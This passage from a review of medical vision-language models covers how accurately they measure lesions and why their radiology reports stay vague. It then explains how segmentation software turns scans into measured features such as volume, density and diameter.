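When two radiologists judge how much a single lesion has changed, 95% of their differences fall within about ±30%, according to a figure cited by Rokuss and colleagues. That range covers nearly the worst case for human readers, while 26% is the model's average error. If the readers' differences follow a bell curve, their average size is about 12%, less than half the model's error. This comparison is rough because the readers were judging change over time and the model was making a single measurement. Still, the guideline used in most cancer trials counts growth of 20% (and at least 5 mm) in the summed diameters of the chosen lesions as progression, so errors as large as the model's could affect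 treatment.

The model also did worse on images unlike its training examples. The team tested it on slices in the two vertical planes, and separately on targets missing from the training set. Many of these targets were organs it had learned to find on CT and now had to find on MRI.

| | Familiar planes and targets | Unseen planes | Unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size (mean relative error) | 26.0% | 36.4% | 34.7% |
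| Lesion detection (F1) | 46.9% | 36.6% | 45.5% |
| Organ detection (F1) | 79.1% | 49.5% | 36.0% |

On the unseen planes, only 8% of the sizes were within 10% of the truth, a third of the share on familiar ones. These scores are still far above those of the model before training. But a kidney tumour is the same object in any plane, and a radiologist would expect to measure it about equally well in each. The drop suggests that part of what the model learned was how particular structures look in axial slices, rather than a general skill of finding edges and measuring between them. (Other teams have trained models for this kind of task, and a later section covers them.)

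### Where the remaining error comes from

MedVision-V0 writes out its steps, so Yao and colleagues could check each one. They compared the model's landmarks with the true ones to get the localisation error as a share of the image's diagonal. To isolate the arithmetic error, they put the model's own landmarks into the same formula in Python and compared the result with the model's answer.

They also trained a second version that hands the calculation to a tool.

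| | Localisation error | Arithmetic error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | 6.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Lesion size, with calculator | 6.2% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Distance | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Distance, with calculator | 1.4% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Angle | 1.6% | 25.9% | 52.1% |
| Angle, with calculator | 1.3% | 0% | 47.4% |

The calculator removed every arithmetic mistake but did not change the size error, because the model was doing correct arithmetic on wrong endpoints. For angles, where the model's arithmetic was poor, perfect arithmetic lowered the error only from 52.1% to 47.4%. Measurement is limited mainly by how accurately the model locates the lesion or landmark.

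The localisation error for lesions, 6% of the image diagonal, is about 30 mm on a slice 360 mm square, while the average error in the sizes was 10.5 mm. Both ends of a diameter can shift in the same direction and leave its length about right, so the model can report a plausible size for a lesion that it has put in the wrong place, and someone reading only the size could not tell.

This analysis applies to a model that had already learned the formula and the units. A calculator might help more with a model that reports tumours several metres long, which has other problems as well. But the result suggests that the easiest fix, giving a vision-language model the voxel spacing and a calculator, may not be enough, because the model would still have to find the edges of the lesion itself.

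### A segmentation model on the same lesions

Segmentation software is built to find edges. Yao and colleagues ran one such program, BiomedParse, on the same questions. It takes an image and a short text such as "liver tumor" and returns a mask. Code then fitted boxes and ellipses to the masks, as it had done to get the true values.

| Lesion size | MedVision-V0 | BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable answer | 100% | 66.4% |
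| Mean relative error, answered questions | 26.0% | 52.4% |
| Within 10% of the truth, all questions | 23.5% | 36.4% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that their model does substantially better, and it does on average error and detection. But in the last row, BiomedParse has more sizes within 10% of the truth, even though the third of lesions for which it gave no usable size count against it. Of the lesions it did measure, 55% were within 10%.

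BiomedParse's average error was still 52.4%, so the other sizes it gave must have been wrong by more than 100% on average. It probably marked the wrong thing in some images, or far too much of the right thing. BiomedParse was often accurate, but it often gave no answer and was sometimes very wrong, whereas MedVision-V0 always gave an answer, which was usually somewhat wrong.

Which of these is better depends on how the output is checked. Software can detect a missing mask and pass the lesion to a radiologist, and it can flag a mask of an absurd size, but it would not flag an answer of 28 mm for a 22 mm lesion. The comparison also does not fully test measuring first and writing afterwards, because it set one general segmentation model, with no further training on these datasets, against a model trained on 121,000 examples from them.

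### Whether the errors change a clinical category

Yao and colleagues tested whether measurement errors matter clinically by converting the true and predicted measurements into clinical categories and counting how often they matched. Their main example is staging kidney tumours by size: T1a up to 40 mm, T1b up to 70 mm, T2a up to 100 mm, and T2b above that. If the model overestimates a 38 mm tumour by 28%, its average error for kidney tumours, the estimate is about 49 mm and the tumour is classified as T1b instead of T1a.

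Simple accuracy is misleading here, since some stages are much more common than others and a model can match often by naming the common ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases that match and $p_e$ the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. MedVision-V0 put 65.7% of the measurements in the right stage, and about 45% would have matched by chance, so its kappa is 0.379.

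The paper's main figure is a weighted kappa, which treats small errors as less serious than large ones. With four stages, an error of one stage counts a ninth as much as an error of three. MedVision-V0 scored 0.726 on this measure, which is substantial agreement on the usual scale. This is much higher than 0.379, which means that most of its mistakes were by a single stage.

The best off-the-shelf model, Gemma 4, scored 0.361. Qwen2.5-VL, from which the team built MedVision-V0, scored −0.051, slightly worse than chance. InternVL3, which measured tumours at several metres, put 99% of its answers in the top stage, though only 7% belonged there.

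The agreement of 0.726 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.428 to 0.858, so the true agreement could be only moderate. The test also stages each slice separately, while a patient's stage depends on the tumour's largest diameter across the whole scan, so the result reflects measurement error and not how accurately patients would be staged. A third of the slices were still assigned the wrong stage, and an error of one stage can matter to the patient.

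Agreement was lower for the position of the jaws, which orthodontists judge from angles on a side-view X-ray. The normal range for the upper jaw is 80 to 84 degrees. MedVision-V0's average error across all the angles it measured was 4.7 degrees, more than the width of that range. Its weighted kappa was 0.332 for the upper jaw and 0.439 for the lower. Of the 17 off-the-shelf models, only one did reliably better than chance on either jaw.

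## Why do the models fall back on vague wording?

MedVision's calculator test showed that a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a lesion's size wrong because it misplaces the lesion's ends. This explains wrong numbers, but not why many descriptions contain no numbers. Common explanations are that the image may lose detail before it reaches the language model, the training text may itself be general, training may favour common phrases, and models may rely on text instead of the image.

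Researchers have directly tested the loss of image detail and the reliance on text, but they have mostly inferred the effects of training text and the training objective. The direct tests usually score answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about how a model words a report.

### Detail lost on the way in

Some vision-language models shrink every image to a small fixed size. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses a design that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, which its image encoder cuts into patches 14 pixels square. If a chest image 350 mm wide were shrunk to this size, a round nodule 5 mm across would be about 5 pixels wide, or roughly a third of the width of a patch.

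- One pixel covers 350 / 336 = 1.04 mm.
- One patch is 14 × 1.04 = 14.6 mm wide, with an area of 213 mm².
- The nodule has an area of π × 2.5² = 19.6 mm².
- The nodule fills 19.6 / 213, or about 9%, of one patch.

The nodule covers about 18 of the 196 pixels in one of the image's 576 patches. It is still present, but less than five pixels wide, so an error of one pixel at its edge changes the measured diameter by about 21%. A blood vessel of the same width, cut across, can look much the same on a single slice. MedGemma 1.5 uses images 896 pixels wide, in which the nodule would fill about two thirds of a patch, but the model later pools every 16 patches into one token.

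The invented 22 mm cyst would still be 21 pixels wide in the smaller image. So shrinking the image can explain why a model overlooks a 5 mm nodule, but it doesn't explain well why a model would write something as vague as "a lesion is seen in the liver".

A tumour can be a much smaller part of the input in a 3D scan than in a 2D image. According to *RadGPT* (Bassi, Yavuz and colleagues, 2025), a tumour can occupy 0.0001% or less of a CT volume, compared with 5% to 10% of an X-ray. In a scan of 512 × 512 × 300 voxels, each 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm, 0.0001% is about 79 voxels, or a lesion roughly 4 mm across.

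Images from the web can also lack the data needed to measure what they show. Bassi and colleagues point out that M3D-Cap, a collection of captioned CT images from the teaching site Radiopaedia, stores scans as ordinary picture files, without the spacing between slices or the Hounsfield units. Even at a higher resolution, a model trained on such files could learn what a cyst looks like but not how to relate a width in pixels to millimetres, or a shade of grey to a density.

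#### Tests of image resolution

Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of lost detail most directly in *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2-VL, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on seven tasks using either shrunken or native-resolution images, then tested each version on both. These are the accuracies for four of the tasks.

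| Task | Trained and tested on shrunken images | Trained and tested at native resolution | Trained at native resolution, tested on shrunken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying cell lines under a microscope | 91.8% | 97.2% | 48.5% |
| Questions on microscope slides of tissue | 61.0% | 61.5% | 54.5% |
| Radiology questions (VQA-RAD) | 30.9% | 42.5% | 38.5% |
| Mixed clinical images (SLAKE) | 56.6% | 60.2% | 54.7% |

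Native resolution helped on all seven tasks, though in some cases only slightly. The large gain on VQA-RAD is partly misleading, because the model scored about 39% on that test before any of this training. Training on shrunken images lowered that score, and training at native resolution raised it by only about three points. The last column shows, separately, that a model can do badly on images whose resolution differs from that of its training images, even when it has learned the task well.

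In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), image classifiers improved most on small focal findings and findings that depend on a clear boundary when X-rays were 512 pixels wide instead of 224. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) compared the same two sizes for training an image encoder. The larger size raised the AUC by 3.3% to 10.7% on four datasets and by 35.8% on a fifth, JSRT, a small collection of X-rays for lung-nodule research.

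Results on CT support this explanation less well. In *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation*, Baharoon, Ma and colleagues had models write findings for 400 scans and scored the text with GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts matching findings and clinically significant errors. Doubling the width and height of each slice lowered the score from 0.366 to 0.328. The encoder was trained on smaller slices, so this could be the mismatch effect that Chen, Burgess and colleagues found. But cutting a larger volume into crops of the size used in training gave 0.344, still below the original score. Baharoon and colleagues suggest that the language models may handle longer inputs poorly, or that the metrics may be unreliable.

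Online services may also discard detail without the user knowing. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested several current services and found that part of an image never reached the model even when the user sent the whole image. Some models were then more likely than others to give a confident wrong answer.

#### Detail that arrives but goes unused

A model can also receive the relevant detail and fail to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from a failure to receive the detail in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models with 7 billion parameters. The study used a probe, a small program that checks whether a model's internal numbers contain information about an object and its colour, material or shape. If the probe finds the information and the model still answers wrongly, the model failed to use it. Most errors across more than 6,000 images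 were of this kind.

Those were everyday images, and a medical encoder could fail differently. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) proposes the opposite for CT, that the image representation is the main bottleneck, because far less CT data exists than ordinary photographs. The paper infers this from how different encoders performed and does not measure where the information disappears. A probe for lesion diameter inside a CT model would help settle the matter. If the encoder's output contained the diameter but the report omitted it, a sharper image would help little.

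### Training text that is already general

A model trained on text that leaves out sizes is unlikely to write them. The clearest example is LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model from Microsoft that Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) trained on figures from medical journals.

The model first learned to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures, then trained on conversations about 60,000 images. GPT-4 had written these conversations from the captions and, in one version, also from sentences in the articles that mentioned the figure. GPT-4 could not see the images, but its instructions were to write as if it could and to avoid numbers and diagnostic information.

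Li and colleagues print one of these conversations with its source, including a caption that describes "a large cavitating lesion" in the right upper lobe of a lung but gives no diameter. When the imaginary user asks for more about the lesion, the answer explains in three sentences what cavitating lesions are and what can cause them, then suggests cancer and recommends a biopsy. So the ban on diagnostic information did not fully work, at least in this example. The missing size is due as much to the caption as to the prompt, because GPT-4 had no measurement to leave out.

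In testing, LLaVA-Med was worse at describing images than at answering questions about them. A separate run of GPT-4 scored the answers, partly on their level of detail. The best version of LLaVA-Med got 55% of the reference answers' score on conversation but only 36% on detailed description. The reference answers had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote them from the captions. These scores fit the idea that general training text produces general descriptions, but they cannot show that the text was the cause.

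#### The HuatuoGPT-Vision prompt

A similar prompt in the HuatuoGPT-Vision paper gave a language model the text around a figure, but not the figure itself, and asked it to describe the image. The prompt also instructed the model to avoid overconfidence and "refrain from giving medical advice or diagnostic information", which is easy to misread as a direct instruction to be vague.

However, HuatuoGPT-Vision's training set did not come from this prompt. Chen, Gui and colleagues followed LLaVA-Med's method and used the prompt to make LLM-Reformatted-60K, a set of 60,000 descriptions to compare with their own data. HuatuoGPT-Vision was trained on PubMedVision, which has 1.3 million question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images, wrote these from both the images and the surrounding text.

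PubMedVision also has some caution built in. For half of its pairs, GPT-4V also received one of ten scenarios, chosen at random. Two of the scenarios, in which an AI model helps a doctor or a patient, leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. If all ten were equally common, these two shaped about a tenth of all pairs. Most of the others ask for detail or a professional discussion.

The published samples vary in detail. One describes a lung mass with spiky edges, names the lung segment it is in and gives its diameter as about 30 mm. Three others describe masses in the sinus, pancreas and liver without giving a size. Seven samples chosen for a paper are too few to estimate how often sizes appear among the 1.3 million pairs.

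Chen, Gui and colleagues also compared four ways of writing the training text. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 descriptions from each and tested it on four sets of medical questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the four sets.

| Source of the 60,000 descriptions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added medical descriptions | 51.0% |
| Original captions and article text | 50.5% |
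| GPT-4 with the text only and the cautious prompt | 53.3% |
| GPT-4V with the image only | 51.4% |
| GPT-4V with the image and the text | 54.2% |

The cautious prompt scored less than one point below the best method. But these tests mostly offered fixed answers, so they could not detect vague writing.

Three medical experts also rated descriptions of 90 images. They found the original captions accurate but incomplete, and the text-only rewrites still incomplete. Descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from both image and text scored highest on completeness and usefulness. It is unclear from these ratings how much of the difference came from cautious wording and how much from not seeing the image, because the two methods differed in both. A cleaner test would give two copies of a model the same images, include sizes in the text for only one copy, and then count the sizes in their reports.

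### An objective that favours the common phrase

During training, a language model learns from real reports to give a high probability to each next token. The penalty for each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This rule can produce both vague reports and invented numbers.

Suppose 100 reports contain the words "A lesion is seen in the liver". In 40 of them the sentence ends there. In the other 60 it continues with "measuring" and one of six sizes, with ten reports for each size. Suppose also that the model cannot read the size from the image. The lowest average penalty then comes from copying these frequencies, with a probability of 40% for the sentence without a size and 10% for each of the six sentences with one:

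$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.6\ln 0.1 \approx 1.75$$

A model that favoured specific sentences, with 10% for no size and 15% for each of the sizes, would have a higher penalty:

$$-0.4\ln 0.1 - 0.6\ln 0.15 \approx 2.06$$

Training therefore pushes the model back to the first set of probabilities. What it writes then depends on how the software picks the text.

| How the software picks the text | Result |
|---|---|
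| Likeliest whole sentence | No size, because 40% beats 10% |
| Likeliest next token at each step | "Measuring", because 60% beats 40%, then one of six equally likely sizes, which is right one time in six |
| Random choice in proportion to the probabilities | No size 40% of the time, the right size 10%, a wrong size 50% |

With the same training and the same lack of information about the lesion, a model can write a vague sentence in one case and make up a measurement in another. Which one it writes depends even on word order. If the reports began "A 22 mm lesion", then straight after "A" the model would give "lesion" a probability of 40% and each size 10%, so picking the likeliest token would also leave out the size.

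Better information from the image leads the model to state a size only if it makes one size likely enough. If the image narrowed the six sizes to two equally likely ones, each sentence with a size would have a probability of 30%, and the sentence without a size would still be the most likely, at 40%. One size must have a probability above two thirds before the sentence stating it becomes more likely than the one without (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). If only 10% of reports left out the size, the threshold would fall to about 11%, and even a one-in-six guess would be more likely than leaving it out. Poor vision and vague training text can therefore reinforce each other.

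The objective also doesn't reward near misses. If the report gives 22 mm, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to "22", so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to 21 or to 80. MedVision's reinforcement learning, by contrast, scored a number by its distance from the true value.

This case is an illustration, not evidence that real models behave this way, though some results resemble it. One of the two CT models in *RadMatch* left out almost every size, while the other included most sizes but often got them wrong. The stock reports from CT-CHAT and SAMF also look like the result of choosing the most common text whatever the scan shows. But these models differ in many ways besides how they pick words, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

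In the closest experiment, Baharoon and colleagues added stock sentences to reports their model had already written. If a chest report did not mention the heart, for example, a program added that the heart was normal, without checking the scan. The average GREEN score rose from 0.392 to 0.470, with the largest gain for the pelvis, from 0.526 to 0.708. Most organs in most patients are normal, so most of the added sentences matched something in the reference reports.

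Another clinical metric, RaTEScore, barely changed (0.599 to 0.601), and the word-overlap score BLEU fell from 0.264 to 0.207. Whether stock sentences raise the score therefore depends on the metric, and a team choosing between models by GREEN could favour one that adds normal findings by default. The experiment does not show how training with the usual penalty affects a model's wording.

### Answers that come from the words

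A model may also produce a plausible answer from the question alone. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping each question fixed and changing the X-ray. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most asking whether a named finding was present. One control was a MedGemma model that received only the question text.

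For each question about a finding, the team swapped in another patient's X-ray. The new patient sometimes had the same answer for that finding and sometimes the opposite one, so a correct reply should have changed only in the second case.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Correct answers kept when the true answer stayed the same | Correct answers changed when the true answer reversed |
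|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 68.8% | 63.4% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 65.0% | 61.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion) | 58.2% | 57.4% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma, text only (27 billion) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med (7 billion) | 47.9% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 (119 billion) | 46.6% | 48.9% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

The text-only model scored higher overall than two models that had the image. On one group of questions, all about findings that were present, it scored 91.8%, more than any model that used the image. That group is a poor test, since always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed.

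Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 did use the image. When the X-ray was swapped for another patient's, they changed about half of their correct answers if the true answer reversed, but only about a quarter if it stayed the same. Still, they kept about half of their answers when the swap made those answers wrong. Some of these errors may come from misreading the second X-ray rather than ignoring it, and the swap does not distinguish between these causes.

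When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, Gemma 4 declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. So these models can detect an unsuitable image but are weak at telling one chest X-ray from another. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored from 50% to 73%.

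Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results. On published diagnostic puzzles that combine images with a patient's story, accuracy rose with the amount of informative text. More than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers to such puzzles came with a flawed explanation, most often because it had misunderstood the image. On Italian medical questions that required an image, replacing the image with a blank one cut GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% but cut three other models' accuracy by less than 10%.

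Reliance on text is therefore well tested, but its link to vague reports is an inference, because a yes-or-no answer has no room for a size or a location. A request to describe a scan contains few clues about the patient, so a model that relies on text has mainly its own previous words to go on. After "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are", the most likely next word is "clear". This could produce reports that fit most patients, such as the repeated normal reports for chest CT.

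### Whether longer reasoning helps

More reasoning should help if a model has the right evidence but answers too quickly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from MedVision's, tested this on 720 published radiology cases in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*. The test cases average about eight images, often from more than one type of scan, and each has five possible diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 55.3% and GPT-5.2 54.9%. All three companies have since released stronger models.

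The team also checked the steps of the models' reasoning and found errors in 44 of 202. Of those errors, 34 (77%) came from reading images or combining evidence across them, and the other 10 were errors of reasoning. With only 44 errors, the true share from images could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 87%. The team had also removed cases that models could solve from the text alone, so image reading matters more here than in an ordinary set of cases.

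In one experiment, the models became more accurate when they received a radiologist's findings for each image and a summary of the case. When they received their own findings and summaries instead, accuracy either barely improved or fell. The radiologists' notes may do more than correct errors in how the models perceive images, since an expert who describes an image has already decided which features matter.

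Longer reasoning raised accuracy overall, but mainly for models that already read the images well. Yao, Wang and colleagues found that the gains were slight and unstable in smaller models. If a model misreads a shadow as a mass, it can use the extra reasoning to justify the wrong diagnosis at greater length. This may partly explain why step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy for most models on M3CoTBench.

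In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) paired each real finding with an invented one and gave a model credit only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. For instance, the model had to confirm thickening of the lung's lining in the upper and middle zones and reject it in the lower zone. Under this rule, GPT-4o answered 24% of the questions about location correctly, compared with 36% for random guessing.

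The team then gave open models GPT-4o's description of each image and asked them to reason from it. Accuracy rose by 9.44 percentage points on average, and Yan and colleagues concluded that poor visual understanding was a major limitation. But accuracy also rose by 6.51 points when the models reasoned from their own descriptions, so GPT-4o's descriptions seem to account for only about three points of the gain. GPT-4o itself lost 3.55 points when it had to describe the image before answering.

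That three-point gain is probably a low estimate of how much accurate visual information could help, because the descriptions came from a model that did worse than chance at locating findings. Yan and colleagues did not test descriptions written by radiologists or values measured by software. Their models were also older and weaker than current ones, and the questions again had fixed answers. The result supports giving a language model better evidence about the image, but it does not show whether the model would include that evidence in a report.

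## How is an image turned into measured features?

A language model can receive measurements of a scan from separate software instead of another model's description. The software applies fixed formulas to the voxels in a segmentation mask. The measurements depend on the mask's quality and on some easily overlooked choices, such as how diameter is defined.

### Four kinds of feature

Software can pass four kinds of feature to a language model. They differ mainly in how easily a doctor can check them.

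| Kind | Example for the invented cyst | Where it comes from | How a doctor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | "Simple cyst, probability 0.91" | A trained classifier | Diagnose the lesion independently |
| Named attribute | "Margin: sharp" | A trained model or a rule that picks from a fixed vocabulary | Look at the margin |
| Physical measurement | "22 mm, 8 Hounsfield units" | Fixed code applied to the mask | Measure the lesion again |
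| Radiomics | "Sphericity 0.98" | Fixed code that computes many statistics at once | Rerun the software with the same settings |

Predicted labels help when a visual pattern is hard to measure. *RadAgents* (2026) describes a system in which several language models call other software to read chest X-rays. For patterns like these, the system uses a classifier trained on four X-ray collections. But the only evidence for a label is its probability, so a doctor who doubts it has to start again from the image.

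Radiomics covers statistics on shape, brightness and texture. One of them is sphericity, which the reference manual *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016) defines as

$$\text{sphericity} = \frac{(36\pi V^2)^{1/3}}{A}$$

where *V* is the region's volume and *A* its surface area. The top of the fraction is the surface area of a ball with the same volume, so a ball scores 1 and a cube 0.81. Surface area needs care because a mask consists of small boxes. Adding up the exposed faces of a ball-shaped mask gives 1.5 times the ball's true area, and so a sphericity of 0.67, however small the voxels are. Fitting a smooth surface to the mask first avoids this.

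The manual also gives accepted values so developers can test their programs. For one reference scan, the accepted sphericity is 0.683 under one set of processing settings and 0.722 under another. Deterministic extraction gives the same value for the same input, but two hospitals with different settings can get different values from the same scan. According to *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), from the same international group, poor reproducibility is a major challenge for the field.

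### Reasoning through named concepts

The idea of making a model work through named intermediate values is older than today's language models. In 2009, researchers built systems of this kind to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks trained end to end soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the approach with neural networks. Their models have the form

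$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where *x* is the image, *g* predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, and *f* predicts the final answer from those concepts alone.

One medical test of bottleneck models used 36,369 knee X-rays. The models first predicted ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard end-to-end model, and one of them matched the standard model with about a quarter of the data. In a second test on photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the standard model 17.5%. The knee task probably suits the method better because radiologists already use those ten features to grade arthritis.

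A person can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee features with the values radiologists had recorded, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model in this test, so it measured the effect of correct values but not how well doctors would spot wrong ones. Correction can also make a model slightly less accurate, as it did for one trained with little weight on getting the concepts right.

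A corrected value fully replaces the original only if the final step has no other access to the image. Otherwise, the model can still use information about a bone spur taken directly from the image, even after someone has corrected the bone spur measurement. The same problem could arise when a language model receives both the scan and a list of measurements.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the same two-part design and directs human corrections to the concepts most likely to change the answer. In both papers, models learn the concepts from labelled examples. Koh and colleagues contrast this with feature engineering, in which people write the functions that compute each feature. The systems described below combine the two methods. A trained model draws the mask, and handwritten code computes the features.

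### From a scan to separate lesions

Two systems show the steps in detail. RadGPT, from Bassi and colleagues, measures tumours on abdominal CT. *BTReport* (Heras Rivera and Chen, 2026) describes a similar system for brain tumours on MRI.

RadGPT segments the image with two trained models, which mark 26 structures, including tumours, organs and the blood vessels around the pancreas. Radiologists corrected the tumour masks for the team's public dataset, but the system can also run without their corrections.

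Segmentation models sometimes mark stray voxels as tumour. RadGPT cleans the mask by erosion, which strips the outer layer of voxels from every marked region and so removes anything smaller than 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. It then expands what is left, keeping only voxels that were in the original mask, which restores most of a real tumour's shape. The size cutoff is set in voxels, so its equivalent in millimetres depends on the voxel spacing. With slices 2.5 mm apart, a lesion marked on only two slices is removed, even though it may be 5 mm thick.

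RadGPT then treats an organ as free of tumours if the total marked volume is below 100 mm³ for the liver or 150 mm³ for the kidneys. The liver limit is the volume of a ball 5.8 mm across. For the pancreas the limit is only 1 mm³, so almost any region that survives erosion counts as a tumour. The team chose each limit to give the best F1 score on a validation set.

A program separates lesions by grouping marked voxels that touch and counting each group as one lesion. The brain tumour system in *GL-Net* uses the same grouping to discard small specks. The method wrongly merges two touching tumours, each 15 mm wide, into a single lesion 30 mm long, and it counts one tumour as two if a gap in the mask divides it.

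### Volume and density

To get a lesion's volume, software multiplies the number of marked voxels by the size of one voxel:

$$V = N \times s_x \times s_y \times s_z$$

Here *N* is the number of voxels and the other terms are the voxel spacings in millimetres. For a lesion of 5,000 voxels, each 0.8 × 0.8 × 2.5 mm:

- One voxel has a volume of 1.6 mm³.
- The lesion has a volume of 5,000 × 1.6 = 8,000 mm³, or 8 mL.
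- A sphere of the same volume has a diameter of (6 × 8,000 / π)^(1/3), or about 24.8 mm.

Diameter changes much more slowly than volume. If a round lesion's diameter grows by 20%, its volume grows by 73%.

Density is the average Hounsfield value of the marked voxels:

$$\text{mean HU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{HU}_i$$

A lesion that is half fluid at 8 units and half solid tissue at 60 units averages 34, which describes neither half. RadGPT therefore also gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the voxel values vary. One example in its prompt is a pancreatic tumour with a mean of 39 units and a standard deviation of 30.

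### What counts as a diameter

Suppose a lesion is an ellipse 30 mm long and 12 mm wide, lying at 45 degrees across the slice. Each side of the smallest upright box around it measures

$$\sqrt{30^2\cos^2 45^\circ + 12^2\sin^2 45^\circ} = 22.8 \text{ mm}$$

Other reasonable definitions give other sizes for the same mask.

| Definition of size | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest diameter | 30 mm |
| Side of the upright bounding box | 22.8 mm |
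| Diagonal of the bounding box | 32.3 mm |
| Diameter of a circle with the same area | 19.0 mm |

The bounding box is especially misleading when doctors compare scans. If the patient lies at a slightly different angle in the next scan and the lesion appears at 20 degrees instead of 45, the longer side of its box becomes 28.5 mm. The lesion seems to have grown by 25%, or 5.7 mm, although it has not changed. This apparent growth would pass the threshold for progression used in most cancer trials (20% and at least 5 mm).

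A diameter can also be measured in any direction through the volume or only within a slice. A lesion shaped like an upright cigar, 40 mm tall and 15 mm wide, has a longest diameter of about 15 mm on horizontal slices and about 40 mm in three dimensions. *Enrichment of the NLST and NSCLC-Radiomics computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations* (2023) gives each of its 14 shape features a standard code and unit, so that "maximum 3D diameter" has one meaning.

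#### The two-diameter rule

Bassi and colleagues measure tumours by the World Health Organization (WHO) standard, which radiologists commonly use. It gives the longest diameter on any horizontal slice and the diameter at right angles to it on the same slice. RadGPT computes them in five steps:

1. Resample the mask to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1 mm.
2. On each slice, find the longest straight line between two points on the tumour's border.
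3. Keep the slice with the longest line and call its length *D*.
4. On that slice, draw two lines parallel to the first, as far apart as possible while still touching the tumour's border. The distance between them is *d*.
5. Report *D* × *d* in centimetres.

The ellipse measures 3.0 × 1.2 cm at any angle. But if a tumour is curved like a banana, the parallel lines enclose the hollow of the curve as well as the tumour, so *d* is larger than the thickness a radiologist would get by measuring straight across the tumour.

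The WHO criteria for treatment response multiply a lesion's two diameters and compare the product before and after treatment, as *Comparison of unidimensional and bidimensional measurements in metastatic non-small cell lung cancer* explains. In 2000 the US National Cancer Institute proposed a simpler rule called RECIST, which adds up only the longest diameters. According to *Research advances in evaluation methods for neoadjuvant therapy of tumors*, a fall of at least 30% in that sum counts as a partial response, and the 20% threshold for progression also comes from this rule. The two rules can give different results. If the 30 × 12 mm lesion shrinks to 30 × 6 mm, the WHO product halves, but the longest diameter, which RECIST uses, does not change. A system should therefore store both diameters and name the rule used for any conclusion about growth.

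### Where the lesion is

Locating a lesion means comparing its mask with a map of the organ. The share of a lesion in region *k* is the number of voxels the two masks have in common, divided by the number in the lesion:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{|T \cap S_k|}{|T|}$$

RadGPT checks which liver segments a tumour overlaps. A rule that accepts any overlap would name even a segment containing a single tumour voxel, so requiring a minimum share of the tumour's voxels would be safer. If 4,000 of a tumour's 5,000 voxels are in segment VI and the rest are in segment VII, the shares are 80% and 20%.

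Getting the map is harder. For the liver, Bassi and colleagues trained a model on 131 scans with the eight segments already marked. They first raised the density of every liver voxel by 200 units, which makes the organ's outline easy for the model to detect.

No public dataset had the parts of the pancreas marked, so the program finds them with a rule based on a nearby artery that the pancreas curves around. It rotates the pancreas until its long axis is horizontal and puts the border between head and body where the artery crosses. It then splits the rest at the midpoint into body and tail. The rule imitates radiologists, who use the same artery as a landmark.

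A large brain tumour pushes the surrounding structures out of place, which can cause errors in software trained on normal brains. Heras Rivera and Chen avoid this by warping an atlas, a standard image of an average healthy brain, to fit the patient's scan. A segmentation model then labels the warped atlas, which contains no tumour, and their program lays the tumour mask over those labels.

### Measurements that point to a diagnosis

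Doctors already use thresholds for some measurements, so a program can compare a measurement with its threshold and report a finding. Each threshold is usually meant for a particular kind of scan, so the program has to check the scan type.

#### Liver density

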